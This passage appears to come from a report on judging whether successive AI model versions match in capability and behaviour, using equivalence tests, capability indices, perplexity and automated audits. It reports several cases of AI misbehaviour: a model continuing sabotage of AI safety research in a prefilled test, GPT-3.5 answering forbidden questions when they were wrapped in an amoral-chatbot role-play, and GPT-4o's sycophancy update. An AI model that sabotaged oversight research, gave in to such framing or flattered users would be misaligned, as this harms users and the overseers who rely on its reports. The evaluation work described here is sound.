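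Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, provide firmer evidence from larger commercial models. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. They compared three pairs of versions on three benchmarks, and in each of the nine comparisons between 12% and 24% of the questions had changed. When they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, the procedure found essentially no changes. All nine comparisons included both improvements and regressions. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, for example, the score on olympiad mathematics rose by 7.3 points, while the success rate fell reliably on 6% of the problems.

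When Xu and Wu drew one attempt per question at random, which makes their results comparable with Singh's, churn was 14.7% overall and ranged from 9% to 24% across the nine comparisons. The overall figure is close to the 13.7% median for the older, amateur-made compressed models in Singh's collection, and about three times the 4.8% for newer, professionally made ones. Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models still had room to change, so churn may be lower elsewhere. Still, a tester who planned a comparison of versions around the 4.8% figure could use far too few questions. At 24% churn, testing against a one-sided margin of two points takes about 3,700 questions. The 24% came from IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions and has 300 questions.

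Asking each question many times averages out the randomness in individual answers, so a tester who cares only about those 300 prompts can measure the difference on them as precisely as the budget allows. Usually, though, the prompts are a sample meant to represent a wider skill. The difference between versions varies from prompt to prompt, so the result depends partly on which prompts were chosen, and only adding more prompts reduces that uncertainty.

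Checking only the questions that an update is likely to break would save effort, but testers would need to predict which ones those are. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for predictors across six updates of small open models. In one example, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. The new version's confidence in its answer was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but no predictor worked best for every task or every update. Cacioli found almost no overlap between the questions that changed for Llama and those that changed for Qwen, so experience with one family of models is a poor guide to another.

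### One-sided tests for dangerous capabilities

For a dangerous capability, a one-sided test is usually enough. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes the medical version, called a non-inferiority test, as a one-sided equivalence test that needs fewer participants. In medicine a lower score is usually worse, but on a test of bioweapons knowledge a higher score is worse, so the tester checks that the upper end of the 90% interval for new score minus old score is below δ.

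Such a test has a 5% chance of passing a version whose true score is higher by the full margin, and the public bears that risk. It also has a 20% chance of failing a version that is no more capable, which wastes the developer's time and money. A regulator who wanted to cut the public's risk to 1% would need about 3,500 questions instead of 2,164, at 14% churn and a two-point margin.

Many of the most informative evaluations have far fewer items than that. A test of whether a model can break into a simulated company network may take hours per attempt, so evaluators might run it only ten times. If the new version fails all ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. To bring that upper limit below 2%, it would have to fail 149 times in a row. Comparisons between versions are even less precise. If two versions each succeed in about half of ten attempts, the 90% interval for the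 difference extends roughly 37 points to each side, and testing against a one-sided margin of ten points would take about 310 attempts per version. Even those attempts would reveal little about performance on other networks. With so few runs, evaluators can report that they found no increase but cannot conclude that there was none.

### Scores at the floor or the ceiling

Two versions that both score zero on a test, or both score 100%, look equivalent even if their abilities differ. Medical statisticians would say that such a test lacks assay sensitivity, meaning that it cannot detect a real difference. A version that scores zero on a dangerous task could be far from succeeding or one small improvement away.

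The problem also affects tests with middling scores if the models always get some questions right and always get the others wrong. In Cacioli's study, 52% of the questions for the Llama pair and 67% for the Qwen pair fell into one of these two groups. Xu and Wu tried 30 questions from each of several popular benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, only two of the 30 had a success rate between 10% and 90% for any of the three GPT models.

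Such questions make equivalence easier to prove, because they lower the churn without testing anything. They also allow larger changes on the remaining questions. If only one question in 15 can change, a margin of two points on the whole test allows a change of 30 points on the questions that can. A tester can avoid this by setting the margin for those questions alone, as long as the tester picks them out before comparing the versions.

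In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution when testing whether models solve logic puzzles equally well in English and Korean. They set a margin of ten points in advance and left out three models that scored below 3% overall. One of the three had scored 0.5% on the translated puzzles in English and 0.4% in Korean. It would easily have met the margin, but its result would have shown nothing about language. The remaining 12 models met the margin, with differences from −2.7 to +5.0 points.

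Another safeguard is to show that the test can detect the ability in a model known to have it. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models whether someone had just altered their internal computations. Their answers were no better than guesses, and an equivalence test put any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. A model that Ferrara had trained for the task correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs, which showed that the eight models lacked the ability and that the test hadn't simply failed to detect it. For a dangerous capability, evaluators could include a model already known to be stronger and confirm that it scores higher.

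### When the scoring changes

A benchmark score also depends on the software that reads the answers. Singh ran a small Qwen model on 1,000 school mathematics problems and scored the same outputs with two filters that come with the standard testing software. The stricter filter gave a score of 0.232 and the other gave 0.566. The stricter one rejected answers for reasons such as a dollar sign in front of the number. If a developer scored the reference model with one filter and the new version with the other, the difference between the filters could hide a real change between the models.

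Both versions must go through the same filter, but the choice of filter can still decide the result. In Xu and Wu's study, the IFBench score fell from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.9 points under strict scoring and by 0.04 points under a looser rule that forgives small formatting errors. The strict figure is the relevant one for a company whose software has to read the output. The looser rule is usually better for measuring a dangerous capability, because a small formatting error doesn't make an answer much less useful to someone who wants help with a weapon.

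The wording of the prompt matters too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares successive versions of models that judge whether a document answers a search query. In nearly every model family, new versions lost many more of their predecessors' correct judgments with one of two established prompts than with the other. Some early Llama versions often failed to give a valid score with the prompt that produced more losses, so they had fewer correct judgments to lose, and the regression rates measured for later versions looked artificially low.

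The safest approach is to run new tests on both versions with the same questions, prompts and software, and to keep the raw outputs so that others can rescore them. Relying on an old published score is risky. In 36 of the comparisons that Singh had to discard, the public records for the two models had no questions in common, and nobody could have noticed this from the scores alone.

### Passing every benchmark

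A regulator will probably want more than one benchmark, and the EU Code's condition covers all the suitable ones. Suppose a new version truly matches the reference model on ten independent benchmarks, and each test has an 80% chance of showing it. The chance that all ten tests succeed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If each test is two-sided and uses Singh's question counts, its chance of success is 60%, and the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6%.

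For an 80% chance of passing all ten tests, each test needs a 98% chance of passing. At 14% churn and a one-sided margin of two points, that takes about 4,700 questions per benchmark instead of 2,164. Real benchmarks test overlapping skills, so their results tend to rise and fall together, and the true chance of passing all ten is somewhat higher than 80%.

In return, the strict rule gives a version that exceeds the margin on even one benchmark at most a 5% chance of passing them all, however many there are. If the regulator required only nine passes out of ten, a version that had become far better at virology and nothing else could fail the virology test and still qualify. A single composite index would need fewer questions, but it could miss the same change.

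## Can one overall capability figure settle the comparison?

Combining many benchmarks into one index would replace a long list of comparisons with a single one and avoid the problem of individual benchmarks' short useful lives. The newsletter Understanding AI traces this problem for MMLU, a 57-subject exam. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU results. An index that joins old, easy tests to new, hard ones can keep rising after scores on the old ones have levelled off.

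### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known index of this kind comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It uses the same S-shaped curve from educational testing that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use for capability, but treats a whole benchmark as if it were one exam question. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

$$s_{mb} = \sigma\big(a_b(\theta_m - d_b)\big),$$

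where θ is the model's ability, *d* the benchmark's difficulty and *a* its slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 160 should score 73% and a model at 170 should score 88%.

Epoch estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes from a table of published scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A computer searches for the values that come closest to reproducing the table. Many cells are empty because nobody runs every model on every test. The online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method works despite these gaps. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B link tests A and C.

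The scale is arbitrary, because adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would leave all predicted scores unchanged. Someone therefore has to fix a reference point, such as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each ability estimate also has a margin of error. Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

### Two different models with the same index

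Suppose an index rests on one coding benchmark and one biology benchmark, both with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. Version X scores 80% on coding and 40% on biology, and version Y scores 40% and 80%. The formula allows each version only one ability, which predicts the same score on both tests, so the best fit is the ability that predicts the average, 60%:

$$\theta = 150 + \frac{\ln(0.6/0.4)}{0.1} \approx 154.$$

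Both versions get an index of 154, although Y answers twice as many biology questions correctly.

The choice of benchmarks can also create a gap between the two indices. If Epoch added two more coding tests just like the first, X's average would rise to 70% and Y's would fall to 50%. Their indices would then be about 158 and 150, though neither version had changed.

The slopes can also make the index insensitive to a dangerous skill. A benchmark gets a steep slope if its scores climb in step with the models' overall ability, and steep benchmarks generally have more influence on the index. That is sensible for measuring what the tests have in common. But if a dangerous skill depends mostly on whether the developer trained on certain specialist data, scores on a test of that skill would track overall ability poorly, so the test would get a shallow slope and little weight.

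### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic calculates its own variant, the AECI. According to the summary *Epoch AI*, it draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores cannot be compared with Epoch's public ones. In July 2026 Anthropic reported an AECI of 162.1 for Claude Opus 5 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3, from 40 benchmarks) and 161.3 for Claude Mythos 5 (157.3 to 165.4, from 67). It called the two "statistically indistinguishable".

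Failing to find a difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 does not show that they are equivalent. Anthropic stated no equivalence margin and gave no interval for the difference between the two scores. If the errors in the scores were independent, the 90% interval for the difference would run from about 4.4 points in Mythos 5's favour to 6.0 in Opus 5's. The true interval may be narrower because the two models share some benchmarks. Anthropic had put the earlier trend among its leading models at about 13.6 points a year, so a six-point difference would equal more than five months of progress.

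However, Anthropic's intervals are probably too narrow. Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the spread of the results. Because these subsets overlap heavily, the spread for a simple average would be only half the standard error that would apply if the benchmarks were a random sample of all the tests one might have chosen (√(0.2/0.8) = 0.5). The index is not a simple average, but something similar should hold.

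Anthropic also refits the whole index whenever it adds models, which slightly changes the old scores. A fair comparison therefore takes both versions' scores from the same fit.

### Time horizons and effective compute

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses ability in a more familiar unit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need for it, that the model completes half the time. METR fits

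$$P = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big),$$

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* the model's horizon and β the slope. This is the same curve as in Epoch's index, except that human time stands in for difficulty. It is an imperfect substitute, because long tasks often need more specialised knowledge as well as more time.

The margins of error can be wide. In December 2025 METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper limit is about eleven times the lower one, or three and a half doublings. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so the interval spans roughly a year of progress. Two versions that attempt the same tasks share part of this error, so a tester can estimate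 the ratio of their horizons more precisely than either horizon alone.

Effective compute, which Anthropic's old policy used as its threshold, expresses a model's ability as an amount of training computation. Epoch AI similarly combines its index scores with data on how much computation went into each model to estimate how much of the progress came from more computation and how much from better software.

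Converting index points into computation magnifies the uncertainty. If a tenfold increase in computation adds ten points to the index, a difference of Δ points corresponds to a factor of 10^(Δ/10), and the interval for Opus 5 and Mythos 5 runs from a factor of 0.36 to 4.0. Anthropic's old threshold was a factor of four, so the ratio between two models with almost the same score could fall on either side of it.

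Outsiders also have to guess how much computation a developer used. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, far less than outsiders had assumed. Anyone who relied on the outside estimates would have overestimated how much of Claude's progress came from computation rather than better methods.

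### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a yardstick that needs no benchmarks at all. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a large body of text, the tester averages the negative logarithms:

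$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i.$$

*L* is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. Lower values of both are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use this figure to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants labs to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. A week later, OpenAI's leaders backed the idea and called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the leaders did not name a first limit, anyone to check compliance or a penalty.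 The proposal is meant to limit how capable AI becomes, but a regulator could easily be tempted to use the same figure to judge whether two versions are equivalent.

Perplexity has no ceiling of the kind that made MMLU useless. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that falls in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, while many benchmarks became obsolete. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of text from its codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

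The reply from Anthropic came on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a poor basis for a limit. Developers measure it on the base model, before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve science problems or write code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, set OpenAI's losses beside the same models' AECI scores, and Faisal gives the figures:

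| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models differ in loss by at most 0.002 but in AECI by 22 points. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a similar but smaller gap, with nearly equal losses and AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to put a lower limit on a model's capability but not an upper one.

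Kaplan uses Anthropic's own index to judge a competitor's measure, but OpenAI's figures alone lead to much the same conclusion. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Few people who have used both models would call them equivalent.

A model with lower loss can even be less accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyzes mathematically when this happens. For example, on 100 questions with two possible answers, one model might give the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, while another gives it 0.99 on 90 questions and 0.2 on the other ten. If both choose the likelier answer, the first gets all 100 right and the second gets 90, but their average log losses are 0.51 and 0.17. The second model has the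 lower loss because its higher confidence on the 90 questions outweighs its ten mistakes.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also argues that developers could game the measure at almost no cost, by changing training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones, they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. A developer who wants to show that a new version is no more capable has the same motive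 to make the loss look worse.

The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Larsen and colleagues list four problems that Pachocki's post acknowledges, including the difficulty of comparing labs and the failure to count advances outside pretraining. They still favour a limit on perplexity as part of a larger set of rules. Kaplan also supports sharing the figures, but would add a measure of capability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

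Pretraining loss cannot settle a comparison between successive versions because it leaves out the effects of post-training. Two versions built on the same base model have the same pretraining loss by definition. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, including the one that made it sycophantic, involved new post-training, so a measurement taken before post-training could not have detected the change.

### Do abilities rise together?

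A single figure would be a good summary if all of a model's abilities rose together, and over several years they largely have. A newer model that is much better at mathematics is usually better at programming too. Epoch AI compares its capability index with other measures, including METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Progress sped up by 90% on the index in April 2024 and by 40% on the time horizon that October, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

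This pattern is less informative about two neighbouring versions. Suppose a model's ability at each skill is its general ability plus a separate component for that skill, with a standard deviation of five points. The correlation between two skills across a group of models is then

$$r = \frac{v}{v + 25},$$

where *v* is the variance of general ability in the group. Among models from several years, whose general abilities might have a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation is 0.90. Among close contemporaries with a standard deviation of two points, it is 0.14. The skills are no more independent in the second group, but the models differ so little in general ability that the separate components dominate.

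Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have nearly the same index but different strengths. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 achieved a 14-fold speed-up on a hard exercise in making AI training more efficient, while Mythos 5 achieved an eightfold one. But Mythos 5 passed 85% of the tests in a compiler-writing task, compared with 81% for Opus 5. Opus 5 was better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, at finding software vulnerabilities, but substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

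The index has Opus 5 slightly ahead of Mythos 5, but Anthropic judged Opus 5 the less capable of the two at helping to develop novel biological weapons. In biology, Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on the automated tests. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early snapshot of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are very few, but the result contributed to Anthropic's judgement.

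*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found a similar gap in ordinary work between two models that roughly tie on Epoch's index. Epoch gave the models tasks drawn from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The tasks come from a single organisation, so the gap might be smaller or larger elsewhere. Still, a benchmark with short, checkable answers would rarely expose the models' typical faults in research tasks, such as settling for a first attempt or failing to pick out the main finding.

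### What an index can screen for

An index is useful for detecting large capability gains. If a new version scores well above the reference model, by more than the uncertainty in the difference, the two are not equivalent in capability, and the developer can go straight to a full assessment without debating individual benchmarks. An index would have flagged the 15.5-point rise from GPT-4o to o1, which a limit on pretraining loss would have missed.

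An AECI score equal to or slightly below the reference model's is not enough to clear a new version. If Opus 5 were the reference model and Mythos 5 the new version, the score would drop by 0.8 points even though the ability to exploit software vulnerabilities would rise substantially. The AECI is also not designed to measure propensities or safeguards.

A separate index for each risk would help and would suit the EU Code, which requires a separate comparison for each risk. But even an index limited to cybersecurity could average a decline in the ability to find vulnerabilities with an improvement in the ability to exploit them. Anthropic used the AECI mainly to check whether progress was accelerating. To judge whether Opus 5 could automate AI research, it relied most on the experience of staff who worked with the model, and the model did not seem close to replacing them.

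## How can one test whether two versions behave alike?

Capability indices don't measure how a model tends to behave, so a regulator needs other tests to find out whether a new version flatters, deceives or refuses more than the reference model. Unlike many capability tests, tests of behavior often have no answer key, so a judge, now often another AI model, has to assess the outputs. A fair comparison requires the same situation and the same judge for both versions, which is harder to arrange the more freely a test lets the models act.

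### The same prompts for both versions

The simplest method is to send one set of prompts to both versions, with the same settings, and compare the answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They kept the default system prompt, set the temperature to 0.1 to limit randomness, and used eight tasks, including medical exam questions and opinion polls.

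They also measured how often two runs of the same version gave different answers to the opinion polls. For GPT-3.5, the rate was 2.8% for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, 27% of its answers changed, so randomness accounts for only a small part of the change.

GPT-4 seemed to get much worse at identifying prime numbers between March and June. When prompted to think step by step, it was right 84.0% of the time in March and 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 638 characters to about four, little more than the word "No".

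Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the study showed changed behavior rather than lost capability. The study's first version had used 500 numbers, all prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and got the opposite result. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called a number prime, and the June version almost always called it composite. A model that always answers "composite" scores zero on primes and 100% on composites without being able to tell them apart.

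Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the fall from 84.0% to 51.1% comes from this mixed set. The two findings are compatible because the teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range where about two-thirds of composites are divisible by 2 or 5, which the March version could detect. The June version labeled about 99% of the numbers composite. So the March version did something useful that the June version didn't, though it probably didn't run a full test for primes. To find out whether the June version had lost the ability, a tester would have to try other prompts until the model wrote out its steps, then score those answers.

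Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted on general grounds that GPT-4 had lost capabilities. They argued that a model acquires its capabilities in pretraining, which developers don't repeat for an update, and that the cheaper training afterwards mostly changes behavior. That assumption was fair in 2023 but is much weaker now that reinforcement learning adds so much capability, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 showed.

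A fixed prompt set keeps the prompts, settings and scoring the same across versions, but a simple grader can score a change in format as a change in ability. Chen and colleagues submitted each version's programs to an automatic judge on a coding website. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% in the March version to 10% in the June version, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the rate instead rose from 52% to 70%. The same kind of error favoured the June version on questions that require several look-ups, where GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the surrounding software could not read the format of the March version's answers.

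For free text, automated scores of how similar the wording is can mislead testers, because two versions can word an answer differently and mean the same thing, or differ by one "not" and mean the opposite. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people rate answers from ten models against answers that experts had approved. Automated similarity scores explained less than 2% of the variation in the human ratings. The study compared models from different companies, not successive versions, so its figures for "drift" don't measure the effect of updates.

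### Rewording the question and continuing the conversation

In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) named prompt sensitivity as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models, since a result may reflect the wording more than the model. Testers can check for this by asking the same thing in several ways. For its May 2026 system card on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic collected false premises and asked about each one directly ("Does X exist?") and then in a way that took it for granted ("How is X usually applied?"). A model got credit for honesty only if it rejected the premise both times. A model that rejects a false premise when asked directly but accepts it when the user assumes it would pass a test that used only direct questions.

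Rewording the questions in a test can greatly change the results. Chen and colleagues sent the models 100 questions that they were not supposed to answer. GPT-3.5 answered 2% of them in March and 8% in June. When the same questions came inside a story that told the model to play an amoral chatbot, it answered 100% in March and 96% in June. The June version therefore did slightly worse on the plain questions and slightly better on the reworded ones, though with only 100 questions both changes could be partly due to chance. A tester who used only the plain questions would have thought both versions fairly safe.

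Rewordings add less evidence than new questions do, because a model tends to treat them alike. If a test has *n* questions, each in *k* wordings, and the results for two wordings of one question have a correlation of ρ, the test is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With 100 questions in ten wordings each and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 182, not 1,000. The correlation is probably rising, since Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and the more capable Mythos Preview behave more consistently across variants of a situation than its weaker models do.

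Conversations are harder to hold constant because a user's second message normally depends on the model's first answer, so two versions soon end up in different conversations. A tester can write the user's messages in advance, but they may not fit what the model has just written. The tester can also write the whole beginning, including the model's part, and let each version continue it. The UK AI Security Institute did this with Opus 4.8 and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, using records in which the model appeared to have started sabotaging AI safety research. Opus 4.8 continued the sabotage in 1% of cases and Opus 4.7 in none. The starting point in such a test is the same for both versions, but it may be one that neither would have reached on its own.

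Grading is harder here too, because the grader has to decide whether a refusal in the second message makes up for a harmful detail in the first, or whether a model that gives in after ten rounds of pressure has behaved worse than one that gave a milder answer at once. Testers have to set these rules before they see the results, or the grader may apply different ones to each version.

### Audits by another model

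The range of behaviors to check is far larger than researchers can cover by hand, so Anthropic turned to automated audits and released a tool for them, Petri, in October 2025. Each audit begins with a seed instruction that describes a scenario, such as the model coming across private information that could clear somebody of blame. An auditor model turns the seed into a conversation by writing the system prompt, playing the user, and making up the results when the model under test uses a tool. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for deception, sycophancy, cooperation with misuse and other traits. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 seeds. With two auditors and three judges, each model gets 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores.

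Both versions get the same seeds, auditors, judges and scoring rules, but the conversations differ because the auditor reacts to what each version writes. If one version gives longer answers, the auditor may find more to pursue. Using two auditors is a partial check on this. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran about 1,300 seeds with each of two auditors, and changing the auditor never turned a significant advantage for one model into a significant disadvantage.

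The judge can also be wrong. Write *s* for the average score that a perfect judge would give a version and *b* for the actual judge's average error on it. Then

$$\text{measured difference} = (s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}) + (b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}}).$$

A judge's errors distort the comparison if they depend on which version is being judged. If the judge is equally harsh on both versions, the errors cancel. Anthropic had Opus 4.7 grade how well Opus 4.8 and other models followed the document that sets out Claude's intended values. It warned that a model that reasons like its grader may score well for that reason alone, though it did not think this explained much of Opus 4.8's result. Petri averages judges from different companies, which helps unless they share a bias. Testers also need to keep the judge unchanged, because a new version can be harsher or milder than the old one,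 as the essay-marking models were. If the judge has changed, a difference between new and old audit scores may come from the judge rather than the model being tested.

It is also hard to set an equivalence margin for such scores. Anthropic treats Petri's scores as meaningful mainly in comparison with one another, because they depend on how many of the scenarios could bring out the behavior. Suppose one version deceives the user in four of 181 scenarios and another in eight, a difference of 2.2 percentage points. If the developer adds 181 scenarios that offer no occasion to deceive, the difference shrinks to 1.1 points, although neither version has changed. A margin therefore needs a fixed list of scenarios, preferably only those in which the behavior could occur.

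### Searching for differences nobody thought of

Fixed prompts and scored traits mostly catch what their designers had in mind. An open-ended search starts from the answers instead. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built one that works as follows:

1. Group a set of prompts by topic and have both versions answer them under the same settings.
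2. For each group, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and have it describe how the two versions differ.
3. Give another model that description, a fresh prompt from the same group and one answer to it, without revealing which version wrote the answer. The model scores how well the answer fits the description of one version as opposed to the other.
4. Keep the description if the scores separate the two versions better than chance would, after correcting for the number of descriptions tried.

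To check the method, researchers secretly instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a personality and left the other copy alone. They tried 36 personalities, four times each. Every time, the search identified the personality from at least one group of prompts unrelated to it.

They then compared three open models with altered copies of themselves. The table shows how many descriptions survived, averaged over three runs.

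| Change to the model | Statements about values and personality (135 descriptions) | Text openings to complete (50) | Questions that invite misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Training to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 1 |

A conventional yes-or-no personality test found almost no effect from editing the ten facts, but the search found that the edited model often digressed into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union (one edit concerned Tirana, Albania's capital) and was more willing to justify harm and deception. For the Harry Potter model, the results depended heavily on the prompts. The statements about values revealed no differences, but the text openings revealed that the model left more blanks and got more facts wrong.

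A description can pass this test even when part of it is false, because descriptions often combine several differences. For example, if a description says that one version "reasons step by step and is more honest", the grader may be able to identify that version from its numbered steps alone, even if it is no more honest than the other. Pope and colleagues therefore treat a passing description as a sign of some difference, not as proof of every clause in it.

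Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, applied similar searches to two successive versions of a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used 1,000 prompts from real users to find differences and 500 others to check them. The newer version used more tables and mathematical notation, a change nobody had documented. To confirm this without relying on an AI grader, they had a program count the tables, and found that the share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

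The same searches failed on a model that researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Few of the 1,000 prompts could reveal the assumption, and even on those the model rarely showed it. A test of this size can also miss rare behavior. If a version does something dangerous on one prompt in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 prompts will not reveal it.

Searches also produce false alarms. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested several systems in which a language model looks for patterns in another model's behavior. On average, 40% to 95% of the patterns these systems reported were not real. The study covered single models, but a search for differences between two versions has the same weakness, because a language model can easily infer a false trend from a few examples.

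Their remedy gives each proposed pattern an "e-value", a measure of evidence that would average at most 1 if the pattern did not exist. One can think of it as the winnings of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the pattern is real. A common way to calculate it from an ordinary *p*-value is *E* = 1/(2√*p*). If the system has tested *K* patterns and wants at most a share α of its reported ones to be false on average, it may report the *k* strongest when each of them satisfies

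$$E \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}.$$

With 50 patterns and α = 0.1, a pattern that passes alone needs an e-value of 500, or a *p*-value of one in a million. If ten pass together, each needs an e-value of only 50, or a *p*-value of one in 10,000. The rule is strict, but its guarantee holds however much the patterns overlap. The correction that Pope and colleagues used lacks this guarantee. The strict rule reduced false discoveries to about 10%, but it also lost 36% of the true ones for the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues recovered some of that loss with a method that adapts to the number of patterns it tests.

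Controlling false discoveries helps keep a tester from reporting differences that do not exist, but a regulator worries more about real differences that go unreported, and a stricter rule misses more of them. A search that finds no differences does not prove that two versions are equivalent, just as a non-significant difference in test scores does not.

### How OpenAI missed GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed almost all of the company's checks. OpenAI ran test prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and other areas, had experienced staff talk to the model, evaluated its safety, and tried it on a small number of users. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users rather than problems like flattery, which harms well-meaning users.

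The trial with users was poorly suited to detect the model's sycophancy because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also just added to the model's training as a reward. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings makes a model flatter them, and its higher ratings in a trial then look like an improvement. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

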